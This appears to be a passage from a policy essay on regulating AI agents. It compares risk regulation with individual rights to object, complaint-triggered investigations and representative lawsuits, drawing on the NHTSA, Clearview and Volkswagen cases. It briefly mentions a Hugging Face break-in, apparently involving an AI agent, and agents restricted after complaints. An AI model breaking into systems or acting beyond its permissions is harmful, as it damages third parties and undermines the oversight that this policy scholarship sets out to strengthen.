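Margot Kaminski, who together with Urban also argued for a right to contest AI decisions, sets out the weaknesses of the institutional approach in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023). Regulators who think in terms of risk usually try to fix a technology so that people can use it, and may not ask whether anyone should use it at all. They are better at handling harms they can count than harms such as humiliation, and they can present political choices as technical ones. Risk regulation rarely compensates people who get hurt, and the versions governments apply to AI usually lack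 the feedback that lawsuits provide.

In *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2024) support prevention because people often cannot detect, prove or contest harm from opaque AI systems. But someone still has to decide how much risk to dignity or equality is acceptable, and the AI Act leaves some of those decisions to companies and standards bodies. Orwat and colleagues want more democratic debate about them. Even a precise limit, such as a permitted wrongful cancellation rate of one in 10,000, would involve a judgment about patients' interests.

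*The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (Mei and Sag, 2025) argues that European law already blends the two approaches, and that the individual rights in the GDPR and the AI Act work mainly as tools for managing risk and keeping institutions stable. If this is right, a legislature can judge a right to object partly by how well it helps a regulator control risk. But people may also want such a right for reasons unrelated to total harm.

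### Dignity, dissent and information

Every harm limit above zero leaves some people harmed. Suppose the one-in-10,000 ceiling is in force and Rosa's is the one appointment in 10,000 that is lost. The deployer has obeyed the law, but she may still want an explanation, an apology and a new slot, and the ceiling provides none of these.

In *Binary Governance* (2019), Kaminski argues for combining individual rights with oversight of whole systems, because each makes up for some of the other's weaknesses. Individual rights respect people's dignity by treating them as more than entries in a database. They also force decision-makers to give reasons and can expose errors and bias. Overseers can find patterns that no individual could see, and individual challenges let people question the overseers.

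Refusal also has value for people who disagree with an official judgment. Even if a regulator reasonably finds that an agent is safe enough to read medical correspondence, a patient may reasonably want only humans to read hers. If the clinic can easily accommodate her, an opt-out lets her act on her view without imposing it on everyone else. Similarly, the matplotlib maintainers did not have to prove that code from agents was dangerous before requiring a human to take responsibility for new code.

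Individual complaints also supply information that regulators lack. School officials in Austin showed that a Waymo software update had not solved the problem with school buses, and complaints to AI Village led its organisers to restrict all their agents. But complaints are a biased sample. Rob Pike's complaint got attention partly because he is famous, and people who are ill, busy or unsure of the language may never complain. A regulator that acted only on complaints would neglect these people, so it also needs its own inspections and statistics.

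### Complaints that trigger investigations

Regulators can combine both approaches by letting a complaint start an investigation that protects everyone. Under American car safety law, any interested person can petition NHTSA to investigate a suspected defect, and the agency must grant or deny the petition within 120 days and publish its reasons if it refuses. In October 2009 the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, petitioned NHTSA about older Jeep Grand Cherokees, whose fuel tanks could catch fire in rear-end crashes. NHTSA opened an investigation the following August, well after the deadline. In June 2013 Chrysler agreed to recall about 1.6 million Jeeps.

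The petition reached far more people than had complained, including Jeep owners who knew nothing of the danger, but it took more than three and a half years. A regulator of AI agents would need the power to impose temporary restrictions while it investigated, because a deployer can send a faulty update to millions of users in a day.

European data protection law provides an example involving bystanders. From May 2020, individuals complained to CNIL, the French data protection authority, about the face search company Clearview AI. The campaign group Privacy International followed with a complaint a year later. CNIL investigated and ordered Clearview to stop collecting data on people in France and delete what it had. In October 2022 it fined the company €20 million. The complainants had never been Clearview's customers and did not have to pay for a lawsuit.

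But Clearview did not comply, and in 2023 CNIL added a penalty of €5.2 million. An authority has little power over a company with no base in its territory. CNIL would have more power over frontier developers that sell to European customers, since it could threaten their access to the market.

A similar procedure for agents could require the authority to answer every credible complaint, combine those about the same agent and demand the company's logs. Public officials can already ask for evidence that a bystander would struggle to obtain. More than a dozen American state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios. A duty to answer complaints would create work for the authority, and a competitor could add to it by using AI to generate thousands of false ones. The authority could reduce that problem by checking a sample of complaints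 against booking systems or other records before opening a full investigation.

### Lawsuits by organisations

Organisations can also sue for people whose individual losses are too small to justify suing alone. Nozick, despite his distrust of the state, proposed something similar for pollution. If a polluter costs every American 20 cents, nobody will sue alone. He suggested letting any law firm sue for the whole public, pay a share to everyone who claimed it, and keep what nobody claimed, so that firms would compete to find polluters.

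Volkswagen's diesel scandal shows that a representative case may compensate only the people the organisation represents. The company had fitted cars with software that reduced their emissions during official tests but not on the road. Germany's federation of consumer organisations brought a representative case in 2018, and in 2020 Volkswagen agreed to pay up to €830 million in total to about 260,000 car owners. The settlement did not compensate bystanders who had breathed the exhaust.

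Another German organisation, Deutsche Umwelthilfe, defended those people's interests by suing public authorities over cities whose air exceeded the EU limit for nitrogen dioxide. In February 2018 Germany's highest administrative court ruled that cities could ban older diesel vehicles to meet the limit, and Stuttgart introduced a ban the next year. No resident had to prove that exhaust had made her ill, because the organisation could rely on a public limit of 40 micrograms per cubic metre, averaged over a year, and on readings from monitoring stations.

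The EU's Representative Actions Directive now lets approved organisations sue companies that break certain laws, including the GDPR and the AI Act. An organisation can get an order stopping the practice without proving that anyone lost money or that the company was careless. The directive protects only consumers, so Hugging Face could not benefit. Rosa might, if a court accepted that a patient who never used the assistant counts as a consumer. But an organisation acting for her would still need to identify a rule that the deployer had broken, and no rule limits cancelled appointments the way one limits nitrogen dioxide.
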